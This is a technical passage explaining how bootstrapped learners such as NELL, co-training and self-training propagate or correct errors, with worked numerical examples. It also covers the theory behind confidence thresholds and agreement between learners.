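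NELL had also kept exclusion, type checking, and subset links, such as the one that makes every beverage a food. A new category inherited most of its exclusions from the more general category above it, so the people adding it did not have to declare every pair.

NELL produced some of the new constraints itself. One of its components searched the knowledge base for rules of the form

$$R_1(x,y)\wedge R_2(y,z)\rightarrow R_3(x,z)$$

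NELL learns rules that are a type of Horn clause, which derives one conclusion from a set of conditions. In an early example from Carlson's thesis, if an athlete plays for a team, and the team plays in a league, then the athlete plays in that league. NELL assigned this rule a probability of 0.90. It uses such rules to add new beliefs, and retraining on those beliefs ties together the extractors for all three relations. By 2018 it had learned hundreds of thousands of rules of this and related kinds.

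NELL mostly enforces its constraints softly, so a belief that violates one loses support but may survive. Under hard enforcement, NELL would have to choose between "apple" as a food and "apple" as a company, although both are correct. One badly extracted phrase could also block a true fact, as may have happened to CSEAL's products.

NELL also applies the constraints only locally. Tens of millions of noun phrases give about $10^{17}$ possible relation instances, far too many to evaluate together. So each component may propose only a limited number of candidates, and when one belief changes, NELL reconsiders only the beliefs that share a constraint with it. For example, if NELL drops the belief that the Maple Leafs are a sports team, it may reconsider in the same round whether they play in the National Hockey League. It reconsiders whether each of their players plays in that league only in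 a later round, if the belief about the team's league changes, because no constraint links the players' league directly to the Maple Leafs being a sports team. This keeps each round manageable, but contradictory beliefs can remain in the knowledge base for several rounds.

### Missing rivals and loose types

Exclusion works only if the ontology includes the category that the errors belong to. Mitchell and colleagues report that well under half of NELL's 1,000 most confident entries for "machine learning author" were correct. Many of the errors were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut. The exclusions with cities and emotions don't catch these errors, because a computer scientist is neither. The researchers suggest adding a similar but mutually exclusive category, such as authors in human-computer interaction.

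Carlson found the same problem in the NELL prototype. Its category for ethnic groups drifted into languages because the ontology had no category for languages. Phrases such as "speaks X" and "X grammar" would have been strong evidence that X was a language, but without that category they did not count against X being an ethnic group.

The problem affects relations too. CPL's "state has capital" relation drifted toward "state contains city" because every wrong answer was still a city in the right state and so passed the type check. Carlson suggests rejecting patterns that produce several capitals for one state, since each state has only one. Snowball had used the same kind of check for company headquarters.

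Type checking is also no more reliable than the categories it uses. In the CPL experiment, only 20% of the entries for sports equipment were correct, and only 33% of those for the relation between sports and their equipment. One fact promoted for that relation listed "player" as equipment used in soccer.

In the prototype, the relation between a product and its type failed because the second argument only had to belong to "item", a general category near the top of the ontology. The prototype therefore accepted that Microsoft Office is a kind of "PC" and Photoshop a kind of "graphics". The precision of new instances was 28%, 44% and 20% over three successive 22-round periods. The corresponding relation in the CPL experiment required its second argument to be a product type, and its precision was 73%. The prototype also ran for longer and used more components, so the looser type requirement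 may not account for the whole difference.

Constraints that the program learns for itself can add to its errors. The prototype learned that every team that plays football plays in the National Football League, because it had no examples of football teams outside the league. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a learner can check whether its beliefs are consistent with each other, but cannot directly observe whether they are correct. If it puts a college football team in the NFL, the exclusion and type constraints don't catch the error, because the college team is a team and the NFL is a league.

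## When two learners can correct each other

If NELL's sentence reader and its list reader both classify Pittsburgh as a city, their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they would have disagreed if one were wrong. Between 1998 and 2004, researchers studying co-training, in which two models supply labels for each other, worked out when agreement is evidence in this sense. They proved that under certain conditions a learner can reduce its error using only unlabelled data. Without those conditions, co-training can increase both agreement and error.

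### Errors that look like random noise

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied a program that finds the home pages of university courses. Each page has two views: $x_1$, the words on the page, and $x_2$, the words in links that point to it. Their proof requires each view to be sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to classify every page correctly. It also requires a weakly useful first classifier, which accepts a reasonable share of pages and is right about them more often than chance. Finally, the views must be conditionally independent given the label $y$:

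$$\Pr(x_1,x_2\mid y)=\Pr(x_1\mid y)\,\Pr(x_2\mid y)$$

This means that for anyone who already knows whether a page is a course page, its text gives no further information about its links.

In Blum and Mitchell's data, 22% of pages were course pages. Suppose the first classifier accepts every page that contains the word "handouts", and suppose that word occurs on 10% of all pages, 60% of which are course pages. This classifier misses 73% of course pages, and 40% of the pages it accepts are not course pages.

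A second classifier, which sees only the links, now trains on those labels. Suppose the word "syllabus" occurs in links to 50% of course pages and 1% of other pages. Because the views are independent, these rates are the same whether or not a page contains "handouts". So "syllabus" occurs in links to about 30% of the pages labelled positive and 10% of those labelled negative, and the second classifier correctly learns that it indicates a course. The wrong labels narrow the gap between the two rates but don't favour any misleading word, because the links to the wrongly accepted pages are typical of links to non-course pages.

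Blum and Mitchell's proof expresses this in terms of two noise rates, the share of positives labelled negative ($\alpha$) and the share of negatives labelled positive ($\beta$):

$$\alpha+\beta=1-\frac{c\,(q-p)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all pages that are positive, $c$ is the share that the first classifier accepts, and $q$ is the share of accepted pages that are positive. In the example, the noise rates are 0.73 and 0.05, which sum to 0.78. Given enough data, a learning method that tolerates random label noise will succeed as long as this sum is below 1, which is true whenever $q$ exceeds $p$.

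If the views are dependent, however, the noise is no longer random. Suppose most of the wrongly accepted pages are about seminars, and the links to them say "seminar". That word is then much more common among the positive examples than the negative ones, so the second classifier learns that it indicates a course. The classifier then accepts more seminar pages and passes them back to the first classifier as examples.

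Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, starting with 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the one page it was most confident was positive and the three it was most confident were negative. These are the error rates on held-out pages, averaged over five random splits:

| Training | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
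|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Labelling every page negative would give an error rate of 22%. The link classifier barely improved, which Blum and Mitchell thought might be because links contain too few words to classify a page well. If so, the link view was not sufficient, yet co-training still halved the page classifier's error. They cautioned that they had tested only one dataset and one category.

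Blum and Mitchell also doubted the independence assumption. It seemed somewhat plausible because a page and the links to it usually have different authors. But if it held exactly, only four ways of labelling the pages would be consistent across both views: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. Unlabelled pages alone would then almost determine the answer, which they took as a sign that the assumption was "not really so plausible after all".

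### What disagreement reveals about error

Independence also makes it possible to limit the error rate without checking any answers. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels and make independent errors at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

$$d=e_1(1-e_2)+e_2(1-e_1)=e_1+e_2-2e_1e_2$$

Subtracting $e_1$ from both sides gives

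$$d-e_1=e_2(1-2e_1)$$

The right-hand side can't be negative if $e_1$ is below one half, so $d$ is at least $e_1$. By the same argument, $d$ is at least $e_2$. For example, classifiers with error rates of 10% and 20% disagree on 26% of items. If two such classifiers disagree on 5% of items, neither has an error rate above 5%. One rate of disagreement can't determine both error rates, although comparisons among three or more classifiers sometimes can.

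The argument fails if the classifiers are usually wrong. Two classifiers that each err on 90% of items disagree on only 18%, so someone still has to check a few answers to rule this out. It also fails if they share errors. If both are wrong on a share $b$ of the items, then

$$d=e_1+e_2-2b$$

If the two classifiers' errors are independent, $b=e_1e_2$, so two classifiers with error rates of 20% disagree on 32% of items. But if both are wrong on the same 15% of items, they disagree on only 10%, half their true error rate, and if they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree.

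Conditional independence makes errors independent only within each class, so a classifier's error rate must be below one half in every class. The "handouts" classifier fails this test because it misses 73% of course pages. Because the absence of the word is weak evidence, a better rule would leave pages without it unlabelled.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a more general bound that allows abstentions and any number of labels. Take the items that the second rule labels $i$ and on which the first rule doesn't abstain. Let $r_i$ be the share of these that the first rule labels as something else. With high probability, the first rule's error rate on items of class $i$, when it gives a label at all, is at most

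$$\frac{r_i+s_i}{1-2r_i-2s_i}$$

The term $s_i$ allows for sampling error, shrinking as the number of unlabelled items grows and increasing for more complicated rules. With unlimited data it disappears, and 5% disagreement then limits the error to 5.6%. The bound weakens quickly as disagreement rises, to 33% at 20% disagreement and 75% at 30%.

The denominator must be positive for every label. Even then, the proof shows only that the rules sort examples into the right groups, not that they give each group the right name. With two labels, the rules might swap the names, which a few labelled examples would reveal. The bound holds for all pairs of rules at once, so it still applies when a program searches for the pair that agrees best. This supports training two classifiers to agree on unlabelled data, as long as independence holds.

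### The trouble with independence

Dasgupta and colleagues gave a linguistic argument for the assumption. In a simple probabilistic grammar, the type of a phrase determines which contexts it can fill, so the phrase and its context are independent given the type. They added that the assumption is at best approximately true in practice.

The independence assumption can fail for a name like Luxembourg. Suppose 0.1% of all mentions of cities follow "ambassador to". If independence held, 0.1% of mentions of Luxembourg would too, but the true share is surely much higher because Luxembourg is also a country. The type "city" is too broad to make the name independent of its context. A narrower type, such as "city that shares its name with a country", would fit better, but a bootstrapped learner has no such category.

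Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, criticised independence as very restrictive and usually false of real data. He proposed a weaker condition, weak dependence, under which

$$\Pr(S_2\mid S_1)\ge\alpha\,\Pr(S_2)$$

for some fixed $\alpha>0$, where $S_1$ is any set of values of one view and $S_2$ any set of values of the other, among members of the category. For a city learner, the views could be the name and its context. Names and contexts may then be correlated, but every group of names must still occur with every group of contexts at some minimum rate. Even this is demanding, since Chicago may never occur after "ambassador to".

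Both conditions are also stronger than a learner that works in rounds should need. Balcan, Blum and Yang pointed out in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004) that under either one, a learner can extend even a small set of confident labels to nearly the whole category in a single pass. Neither condition therefore explains why practical systems benefit from repeated rounds.

### Expansion

Balcan and colleagues replaced independence with a condition called expansion. Let $S_1$ be the names that the learner confidently accepts as cities, and let $S_2$ be the contexts it confidently accepts as evidence of a city. Counting only true mentions of cities, expansion requires that for any such pair of sets,

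$$\Pr(\text{exactly one accepted})\ge\varepsilon\,\min\bigl[\Pr(\text{both accepted}),\,\Pr(\text{neither accepted})\bigr]$$

for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. A mention with an accepted name and an unfamiliar context can teach the learner a new context, and the reverse can teach it a new name. Expansion ensures that enough such mentions exist until the learner has covered the category.

The table shows two small invented collections of text. Each has four cities, four contexts and eight equally frequent pairings.

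| City | Contexts in the first collection | Contexts in the second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | mayor of X, flights to X | mayor of X, flights to X |
| Lisbon | flights to X, museums in X | mayor of X, flights to X |
| Nairobi | museums in X, suburbs of X | museums in X, suburbs of X |
| Kyoto | suburbs of X, mayor of X | museums in X, suburbs of X |

The pairings in the first collection form a ring. Starting from Chicago, the learner accepts "mayor of X" and "flights to X", which lead to Kyoto and Lisbon. Those cities lead to "suburbs of X" and "museums in X", which both lead to Nairobi. Suppose the learner has accepted only Chicago, Lisbon, "mayor of X" and "flights to X". Then three pairings have both halves accepted, three have neither, and two have exactly one. No other choice of sets gives a lower ratio, so expansion holds with $\varepsilon=2/3$.

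In the second collection, with the same accepted names and contexts, four pairings have both parts accepted and the other four have neither. No pairing has only one part accepted, so expansion fails for every positive $\varepsilon$. A learner that starts from Chicago finds Lisbon and then stops, having made no mistakes.

Independence would require every city to occur with every context at the same relative rate. The ring lacks half the possible links but still expands, and much sparser graphs can also expand. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each view consists of many clusters, and each cluster in one view occurs with only three in the other. A random graph of this kind is very likely to expand.

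For an initial set that covers a share $\rho$ of the category and a target error $\delta$, Balcan and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed is on the order of

$$\frac1\varepsilon\log\frac1\delta+\frac1{\varepsilon\rho}$$

But in return they needed a strong assumption about the learner, that each classifier may leave an item undecided but is never confident and wrong. A program that learns a rectangular region can satisfy this by always choosing the smallest rectangle around its known examples. A pattern such as "live in X" doesn't guarantee this.

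### How errors expand too

Balcan and colleagues also used a rough model to estimate what happens without that guarantee. Let $c_t$ be the share of true members that the learner has accepted after round $t$, and $o_t$ the share of non-members. If both groups expand at the same rate and a fraction $\eta$ of new links lead to the wrong group, then

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\varepsilon c_t(1-c_t)+\eta(o_{t+1}-o_t)$$

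$$o_{t+1}=o_t+\varepsilon o_t(1-o_t)+\eta(c_{t+1}-c_t)$$

with neither value allowed above 1. Suppose the learner starts with 1% of the members and no errors, members and non-members are equally common, and $\varepsilon=1$ and $\eta=0.01$. The equations then give:

| Round | Members accepted | Non-members accepted | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.5% |
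| 4 | 14.9% | 0.3% | 98.0% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 47.5% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 72.9% |
| 8 | 92.4% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| 9 | 99.5% | 13.9% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 25.9% | 79.5% | 87.1% |
| 12 | 100.0% | 69.8% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 50.2% | 50.4% |

The learner seems to work well for eight rounds, then runs out of new members while its errors keep multiplying. After round 9, almost all of the increase in errors comes from non-members the learner has already accepted, which lead it to others like them. This is the simplest form of error entrenchment, and fixing the wrong links between the groups at that point would barely slow the decline.

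Balcan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on random graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, using noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Overall accuracy began to fall at about the predicted point, where $c_t+o_t$ reaches 1. The model's assumption that non-members spread as quickly as members is pessimistic, because mutual exclusion can slow non-members.

*Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training* (2025) gives a more optimistic theoretical result. It presents a proof that, under standard co-training assumptions, exchanging labels reduces the expected error geometrically until it reaches a minimum. A simple equation illustrates how repeated self-labelling can either converge like this or diverge:

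$$e_{t+1}=\lambda e_t+b$$

After each round, the error is $\lambda$ times the old error plus an amount $b$. If $\lambda=0.5$ and $b$ is two percentage points, the error settles at 4% regardless of where it starts. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the error grows every round until something external stops it, such as the supply of items running out. Under the co-training assumptions, each learner averages out part of the other's errors, which keeps $\lambda$ below 1. If the learners share their errors, $\lambda$ is not guaranteed to stay below 1.

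### What Yarowsky's procedure minimises

Yarowsky's word-sense program doesn't explicitly divide its evidence into two views. Blum and Mitchell noted that it still fits their framework if one view is the document that contains the word and the other is the surrounding text. In *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm*, Abney (2004) instead asked what quantity the procedure reduces from one round to the next, without assuming anything about the data.

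For each occurrence $x$ of a word, let $\pi_x$ be the model's predicted probabilities for the senses. Let $\phi_x$ put all its probability on the current label, or spread it equally over the senses if the occurrence is unlabelled. Abney's objective is

$$H=\sum_x\bigl[H(\phi_x)+D(\phi_x\,\|\,\pi_x)\bigr]$$

The first term measures uncertainty about the label, and the second measures how far the prediction is from the label. For a word with two senses, an unlabelled occurrence with an even prediction contributes 0.69 to $H$. If the model then predicts the factory sense of "plant" with 60% probability and adopts that label, the contribution falls to 0.51. If retraining raises the prediction to 90%, it falls to 0.11. These numbers are the same whether the label is right or wrong, because only the seeds bring outside information into the objective. A steady fall in $H$ therefore means that the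 labels and predictions fit each other better, not that they are more accurate.

Abney proved that one variant of the procedure reduces $H$ until it reaches a critical point, where no small change clearly reduces it further. Several other variants reduce a related quantity, $K$, which requires every individual clue to agree with the label. To prove these results, Abney had to change the original procedure. In most variants, for example, the model averages the clues instead of using only the strongest, so several weak clues can outweigh a strong one. Abney could not prove anything about the original program's method of learning clues.

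He also showed when $K$ can reach zero, which means that every occurrence has a label and every clue agrees with it completely. In a graph that links each occurrence to its clues, this is possible only if no connected part contains seeds with different labels. If all the seeds in a part have the same label, giving that label to everything in the part makes $K$ zero there. A learner with only city seeds can therefore reach a perfect score by calling every connected phrase a city. Seeds from a rival category in the same part make this impossible, which is another way to see why competing categories help.

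Abney had earlier shown that the procedure works under an assumption he called precision independence. He abandoned that assumption in 2004, partly because it was false for some datasets on which the procedure works well. In *Bootstrapping Feature-Rich Dependency Parsers with Entropic Priors*, Smith and Eisner (2007) built on his analysis by training a sentence parser to fit its labelled examples and to be confident about unlabelled ones. They expected this to work best for models with many redundant features.

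### One model and its own boundary

With a single model, self-training can increase confidence without correcting any errors. Take ten points at positions 0 to 9, where 0 to 4 are truly negative and 5 to 9 truly positive. The model starts with its boundary at 3.5, so it wrongly calls point 4 positive. It estimates the probability that a point at $x$ is positive as

$$\pi(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-3.5)}}$$

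With $k=1$, the model gives point 4 a 62% chance of being positive. It labels all ten points and retrains on those labels, which a boundary at 3.5 separates perfectly. Retraining can then improve the fit only by increasing $k$. At $k=10$, the model is 99.3% confident that point 4 is positive, but its accuracy is still 90%.

Training only on labels with at least 80% confidence doesn't help here. The model leaves out points 3 and 4, but if it places the new boundary midway between the nearest labelled points, 2 and 5, the boundary is again at 3.5.

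The model can correct itself if the data have a gap between the classes and the model must give similar inputs the same label. Suppose the true positives are at 10 to 14 instead, and points one unit apart must have the same label. Points 0 to 4 must then all share one label. The model had labelled points 0 to 3 negative and point 4 positive, so relabelling point 4 as negative requires the fewest changes. In the original example, this requirement would do harm by forcing all ten points to have the same label.

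Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved a general result along these lines. Two inputs count as neighbours if small changes, such as slightly altering an image, can make them overlap. The new model learns to fit the old model's labels and to give the same answer when an input changes slightly, which is called input consistency. Their version of expansion requires that any small set of inputs within a class, together with its neighbours, be at least $c$ times as large as the set itself, with $c>3$. If the old model is wrong on less than a third of each class, then

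$$\text{new error}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{old error}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of inputs for which a small change can alter the true classifier's answer. With an old error of 20%, $c=5$ and $\mu=0$, the new error is at most 10%. Expansion helps here because a small group of wrongly labelled inputs has many more correctly labelled neighbours, and consistency lets those neighbours outvote it. The theorem doesn't say that a model will improve by repeatedly training on its own labels without the consistency requirement.

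### Conditions that the web satisfies

A web extractor can easily meet the requirement for a weakly useful start, since a few seeds are usually enough to find a pattern like "mayor of X". Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL's classifier based on word embeddings, which represent phrases as lists of numbers, chose the right category from 293 options for 88% of new noun phrases.

Sufficiency is harder to satisfy because NELL classifies a phrase rather than each mention of it. One of its classifiers uses only spelling. An ending such as "-burgh" is good evidence for Pittsburgh, but the spelling of "apple" doesn't distinguish the company from the fruit. NELL avoids the contradiction by allowing a phrase to belong to several categories, but this weakens the test, because if one view supports "company" and another supports "food", both may be right.

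Some pairs of views are closer to independent than others. A person who writes a sentence about a city and a person who codes a list of cities usually work separately, so a phrase badly cut from the sentence is unlikely to appear in the list. But the same fact about the world can cause errors in both views. Puerto Rico resembles a US state, so it appears in lists of states and after "governor of" in sentences, and both views then produce the same error of classifying it as a state. Other pairs share a source more directly, as when NELL retrains its embeddings on beliefs that its other components helped to produce.

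Expansion is plausible for large categories such as cities, whose members occur in many overlapping contexts, but less so for rare categories, where a few names may each occur in only one or two. However, the generic patterns that connect a category's members, such as "live in X", often connect them to non-members too.

Input consistency is difficult to apply to short pieces of text. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is brightened, but changing one word in a phrase, as from "cities such as X" to "countries such as X", can change the correct label. Changes that preserve the label, such as replacing "mayor of X" with "X's mayor", are safer, but they connect contexts that already mean nearly the same thing.

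Any web extractor can assign high confidence to a false claim. The city of Freetown matched four of Carlson's five best patterns for countries, so a stricter threshold would have rejected weaker candidates before it.

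## Confidence thresholds and how false beliefs become permanent

In 2010 a short set of hand-written rules, called the Knowledge Integrator, determined which candidates NELL would promote to beliefs. For a candidate proposed by a single component, the threshold was a probability of 0.9. Once a false candidate got past the rules, nothing in the program could remove it.

### The promotion rules

The Knowledge Integrator ran at the end of each round, after the components had proposed candidates and assigned each a probability. Carlson and colleagues write that it promoted any candidate with a probability above 0.9 from a single component. It also promoted candidates with lower probabilities if more than one component had proposed them.

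The coupling constraints could block a promotion. A phrase could not join a category if it already belonged to a mutually exclusive one. Each argument of a relation had to be at least a candidate for the required type, and could not belong to a category that excluded that type. The candidate requirement was loose, because a candidate is only a proposal. Carlson and colleagues list "Dublin Airport" as a city in Ireland among their examples of promoted beliefs. Dublin Airport isn't a city, but it only had to be a candidate city to meet this requirement.

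The Knowledge Integrator could promote at most 250 instances per predicate in each round, or 44,500 across all 178 predicates. NELL promoted about 3,700 per round on average, so the cap rarely mattered.

NELL never demoted a promoted belief, and its components trained on that belief in every later round. Baron commented in an October 2010 blog post, *It's alive! New computer learns language like a human, almost*, that permanent belief "sounds more like religion than science". Together with the exclusion veto, this permanence favoured whichever claim was promoted first. Suppose bird and city are mutually exclusive, and NELL promotes "Phoenix" as a bird before it has enough evidence for the city. It can then never promote Phoenix as a city, or promote any relation that requires Phoenix to be one, however much evidence arrives later.

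### Why four patterns were enough

The Coupled Pattern Learner (CPL) calculated the probability of a candidate from the number of promoted patterns that extracted it, $c$:

$$\text{confidence}=1-0.5^{c}$$

One pattern gives 0.5, two give 0.75, three give 0.875 and four give 0.9375. Four patterns were therefore enough to pass the threshold without support from any other component. NELL's list reader, CSEAL, used the same formula with page templates in place of patterns.

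Carlson and colleagues call the formula a heuristic. It is correct if each pattern is wrong half the time and their errors are independent, because the chance that all $c$ are wrong is then $0.5^c$. Snowball combined its patterns in a similar way but gave each its own confidence. NELL's formula counts every promoted pattern equally, so "live in X" raises the confidence in a candidate city as much as "mayor of X" does.

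Some of the false claims that Baron found on NELL's website have confidence scores that match the formula's values. NELL assigned 50% to metaphors being book writers, 87.5% to metaphors being tools, and 93.8% to "numbers" being a character trait, which are the values for one, three and four patterns. Baron doesn't mention the formula, so the link is an inference. He also reports 91.4% for "security risk" as a board game, which no whole number of patterns gives. That score may have come from NELL's spelling-based classifier, since Risk is a board game and the phrase ends in the same word.

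The four-pattern requirement also gets easier to meet as a category collects more patterns. Mitchell and colleagues reported in October 2010 that NELL had 490 patterns for emotions by its hundredth round. Early ones included "heart filled with X", and later ones included "Friday expressed X" and "browser with JavaScript X". Suppose a phrase that doesn't name an emotion has a 1% chance of occurring with any given pattern, independently of the others. The chance that it matches at least four is about 1 in 23,000 with 20 patterns and 72% with 490.

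### Four patterns from one belief

The independence assumption fails most badly when the patterns have a common origin. Suppose NELL has promoted "Internet cookies" as a baked good, and from that belief alone has learned the patterns "clear your X", "X stored on your computer", "block all X" and "delete X from your browser". The phrase "temporary files" occurs with all four, so its confidence is 0.9375 and NELL promotes it. But all four patterns came from the same false belief, so NELL has counted one piece of evidence four times.

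A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let $s$ be the probability that all the patterns behind a candidate come from one false belief, in which case the candidate is wrong. Otherwise, let the patterns behave as the formula assumes. The probability that the candidate is correct is then

$$(1-s)\,(1-0.5^{c})$$

With $s=0.3$, an invented value, the results are:

| Patterns | NELL's formula | Allowing for a shared false source |
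|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.613 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.656 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.699 |

NELL's formula approaches certainty as patterns accumulate, whereas the corrected probability can never exceed $1-s$, or 0.7 here.

### From cookies to computer files

NELL's best-known error began with the correct belief that "cookies" are a baked good, which it promoted in its first published run. The components treated a noun phrase as a string of letters, so they didn't distinguish the biscuit from browser cookies. CPL found "cookies" in sentences about browser settings and learned the pattern "X are enabled in", which then extracted "persistent cookies" as a candidate baked good.

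The second vote came from the spelling-based classifier, called the Coupled Morphological Classifier (CMC), which learned a weight for each of a phrase's features, such as its words, capital letters and endings. For example, having "peak" as the last word multiplied the odds that a phrase was a mountain by about six. The last word is usually a good guide in English, so a classifier that has learned from "cookies" will rightly accept "oatmeal cookies". But the CMC gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies", so the Knowledge Integrator also promoted "persistent cookies".

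Carlson and colleagues don't report how many patterns extracted the phrase, but one would have been enough. A single pattern gives a confidence of only 0.5, but the 0.9 threshold no longer applied once a second component agreed.

After reading both "I deleted my Internet cookies" and "I deleted my files", NELL went on to classify computer files as baked goods too. According to Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit*, Mitchell said that the mistake "started this whole avalanche of mistakes". Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL* describes a domino effect within the baked goods category, which the researchers noticed because the category's accuracy lagged behind that of others. They corrected it by hand.

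Some invented counts show why CPL's pattern score, the share of a pattern's occurrences that involve accepted instances, could not expose the problem. Suppose "X are enabled in" occurs 100 times and "I deleted my X" 200 times, always in sentences about computers:

| Accepted as baked goods | Score of "X are enabled in" | Score of "I deleted my X" |
|---|---|---|
| cookies | 60 of 100 = 0.60 | 40 of 200 = 0.20 |
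| and persistent cookies, Internet cookies | 85 of 100 = 0.85 | 80 of 200 = 0.40 |
| and files | 85 of 100 = 0.85 | 140 of 200 = 0.70 |
| Occurrences that refer to real baked goods | 0 of 100 | 0 of 200 |

Neither pattern ever refers to a baked good, yet both end with higher scores than "mayor of X" had for cities in the earlier example. You can find the zeros in the last row only by reading the sentences or by using a list of baked goods that NELL didn't compile.

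The exclusion veto was of little use here, because it applied only if "persistent cookies" already belonged to a rival category. The veto could even have protected the error if the ontology had contained an exclusive category for computer files, because the false belief would have prevented NELL from ever adding "files" to that category.

### Agreement between components that share a teacher

Carlson and colleagues chose components that they hoped would make unrelated errors, because the chance that two such components make the same error is the product of their separate chances. CPL assigned each candidate a probability of at least 0.5, and CMC at least 0.75. If both figures were accurate and the errors independent, a candidate with both minimum scores would be wrong $0.5\times0.25=12.5\%$ of the time, slightly more than the 10% that the rule for single components allowed.

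The errors for "persistent cookies" were not independent. CPL took its pattern from the belief "cookies", and CMC had apparently learned from the same category's beliefs to favor phrases ending in that word. If CMC accepts every phrase that ends in "cookies", its agreement doesn't help identify which of them are food, and the chance of error stays at 50%.

CMC also always trained mostly on NELL's own promotions. It worked only on categories with at least 100 promoted instances, and each category had at most 15 human-supplied seeds, so NELL had promoted at least 85% of the examples itself. The minimum gave the classifier enough data to learn from, but it also delayed training until most of that data was unverified.

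More than one component supported about 57% of the 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues took this as general support for their choice of components, though they acknowledged that the errors of CPL and CMC were "not perfectly uncorrelated". But *Never Ending Language Learning* (Mitchell, 2014) points out that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of independence, because shared errors also raise it. A better test would have compared the precision of beliefs supported by one component with that of beliefs supported by several, but the 2010 paper doesn't report these figures separately.

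Agreement between some pairs of components deserved more trust than agreement between others. The sentence reader and the list reader, whose agreement had worked well in Carlson's earlier experiment, also trained on shared beliefs, but they used different material. CMC used no new text and only classified phrases that other components had already proposed, based on their spelling. The Knowledge Integrator's rule treated these cases the same.

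### Beliefs that NELL could revise

By 2018, promotion was no longer final. In the system Mitchell and colleagues describe, components could propose deletions as well as additions in each round. The Knowledge Integrator recorded their recommendations, assigned a new confidence to each belief it considered, and could drop a belief whose confidence had fallen. Because the constraints were now soft, "Phoenix" could be both a bird and a city if the evidence for each was strong enough.

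NELL kept the old rule as its definition of high confidence, which a belief met if one component gave it a confidence of at least 0.9 or if several proposed it independently. In July 2017, NELL held about 117 million beliefs, of which 3.81 million, or 3%, met this standard. *Never-Ending Learning* calls all of them beliefs. *NELL2RDF* (2018), which describes a linked-data version of the knowledge base, still separates candidates from promoted beliefs and gives 0.9 as the minimum for promotion. The distinction continued to affect training. For instance, the component that learned word embeddings used only high-confidence beliefs as positive examples.

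Revision helps when support for a belief weakens. Suppose four patterns support "temporary files" as a baked good, and CPL drops one because it also occurs with many members of a rival category. Under the 2010 formula, confidence in the belief falls from 0.9375 to 0.875. If no other component supports the belief, it loses its high-confidence status and stops serving as a training example. Other patterns may then weaken too, so the error can be undone the same way it spread.

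An entrenched error may never lose support, because the components that re-estimate confidence in it have trained on it. Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL's category of sports team positions had many correct members, such as "quarterback" and "first base", but that NELL had also become strongly confident that phrases ending in "layer" were positions, including "defence layer" and "cloud layer". They don't explain how this began, but the classifier may have learned the ending from "player". They write that NELL had no easy way to determine that most such phrases were not positions.

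A fairer check on "cloud layer" would retrain the components without any of the "layer" phrases and see whether any component still proposed it. Mitchell and colleagues don't describe such a check. NELL had thousands of learned functions and more than 100 million beliefs, so it could not have retrained everything to test each belief, though it might have tested suspicious groups of beliefs.

### What a higher threshold costs

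Raising the threshold seems a simpler remedy, but rare facts often can't meet a higher threshold, even though common ones can. Under NELL's formula, a threshold of 0.95 requires five patterns, 0.99 requires seven, and 0.999 requires ten. The first emotions NELL extracted included "gladness" and "loneliness", which writers mention often. Later additions included "cavilingness", a word that may not occur with seven different patterns anywhere in the collection.

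The loss also compounds, because a learner that promotes fewer instances has fewer examples from which to learn patterns and so finds fewer candidates in the next round. Similarly, CPL found more correct facts without its constraints, but it also made far more errors.

Whether requiring more patterns is worth the loss of candidates depends on the kind of error. If each additional required pattern halves the number of candidates that qualify, raising the requirement from four patterns to seven leaves one eighth of them. If errors are independent, the chance that a candidate is wrong also falls to one eighth, from 6.25% to 0.8%. With the shared false source from the earlier table, the same change reduces that chance only from 34% to 31%, because a false belief that has already produced four patterns can easily produce seven.

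## Counting and combining repeated evidence from the web

NELL's confidence formula also didn't account for the amount of text processed, although a wrong phrase is far more likely to match four patterns in two billion sentences than in a thousand. Between 2004 and 2015, researchers at the University of Washington and Google developed more careful ways to estimate probabilities from repeated evidence. They used these probabilities mainly to judge candidates and fed little of the result back into training.

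### Checking candidates with a search engine

KnowItAll, the Washington system, collected candidates with fixed patterns like Hearst's, such as "cities such as X", and then checked them with search engines. Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues (2004), in *Web-Scale Information Extraction in KnowItAll*, describe the check. For a candidate $I$ and a test phrase $D$, such as "city of X", KnowItAll computed a simple form of pointwise mutual information:

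$$\text{PMI}(I,D)=\frac{\text{hits}(D\text{ with }I\text{ filled in})}{\text{hits}(I)}$$

Suppose 30,000 pages contain "city of Liege" and 1.5 million contain "Liege", while 60,000 contain "city of California" and 300 million contain "California". Dividing the phrase count by the name count gives Liege a score of 0.02 and California 0.0002, so Liege ranks higher as a city even though "city of California" appears on twice as many pages.

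KnowItAll used five test phrases per class and recorded whether the candidate's score passed a threshold for each. A naive Bayes classifier then combined the five results by multiplying odds:

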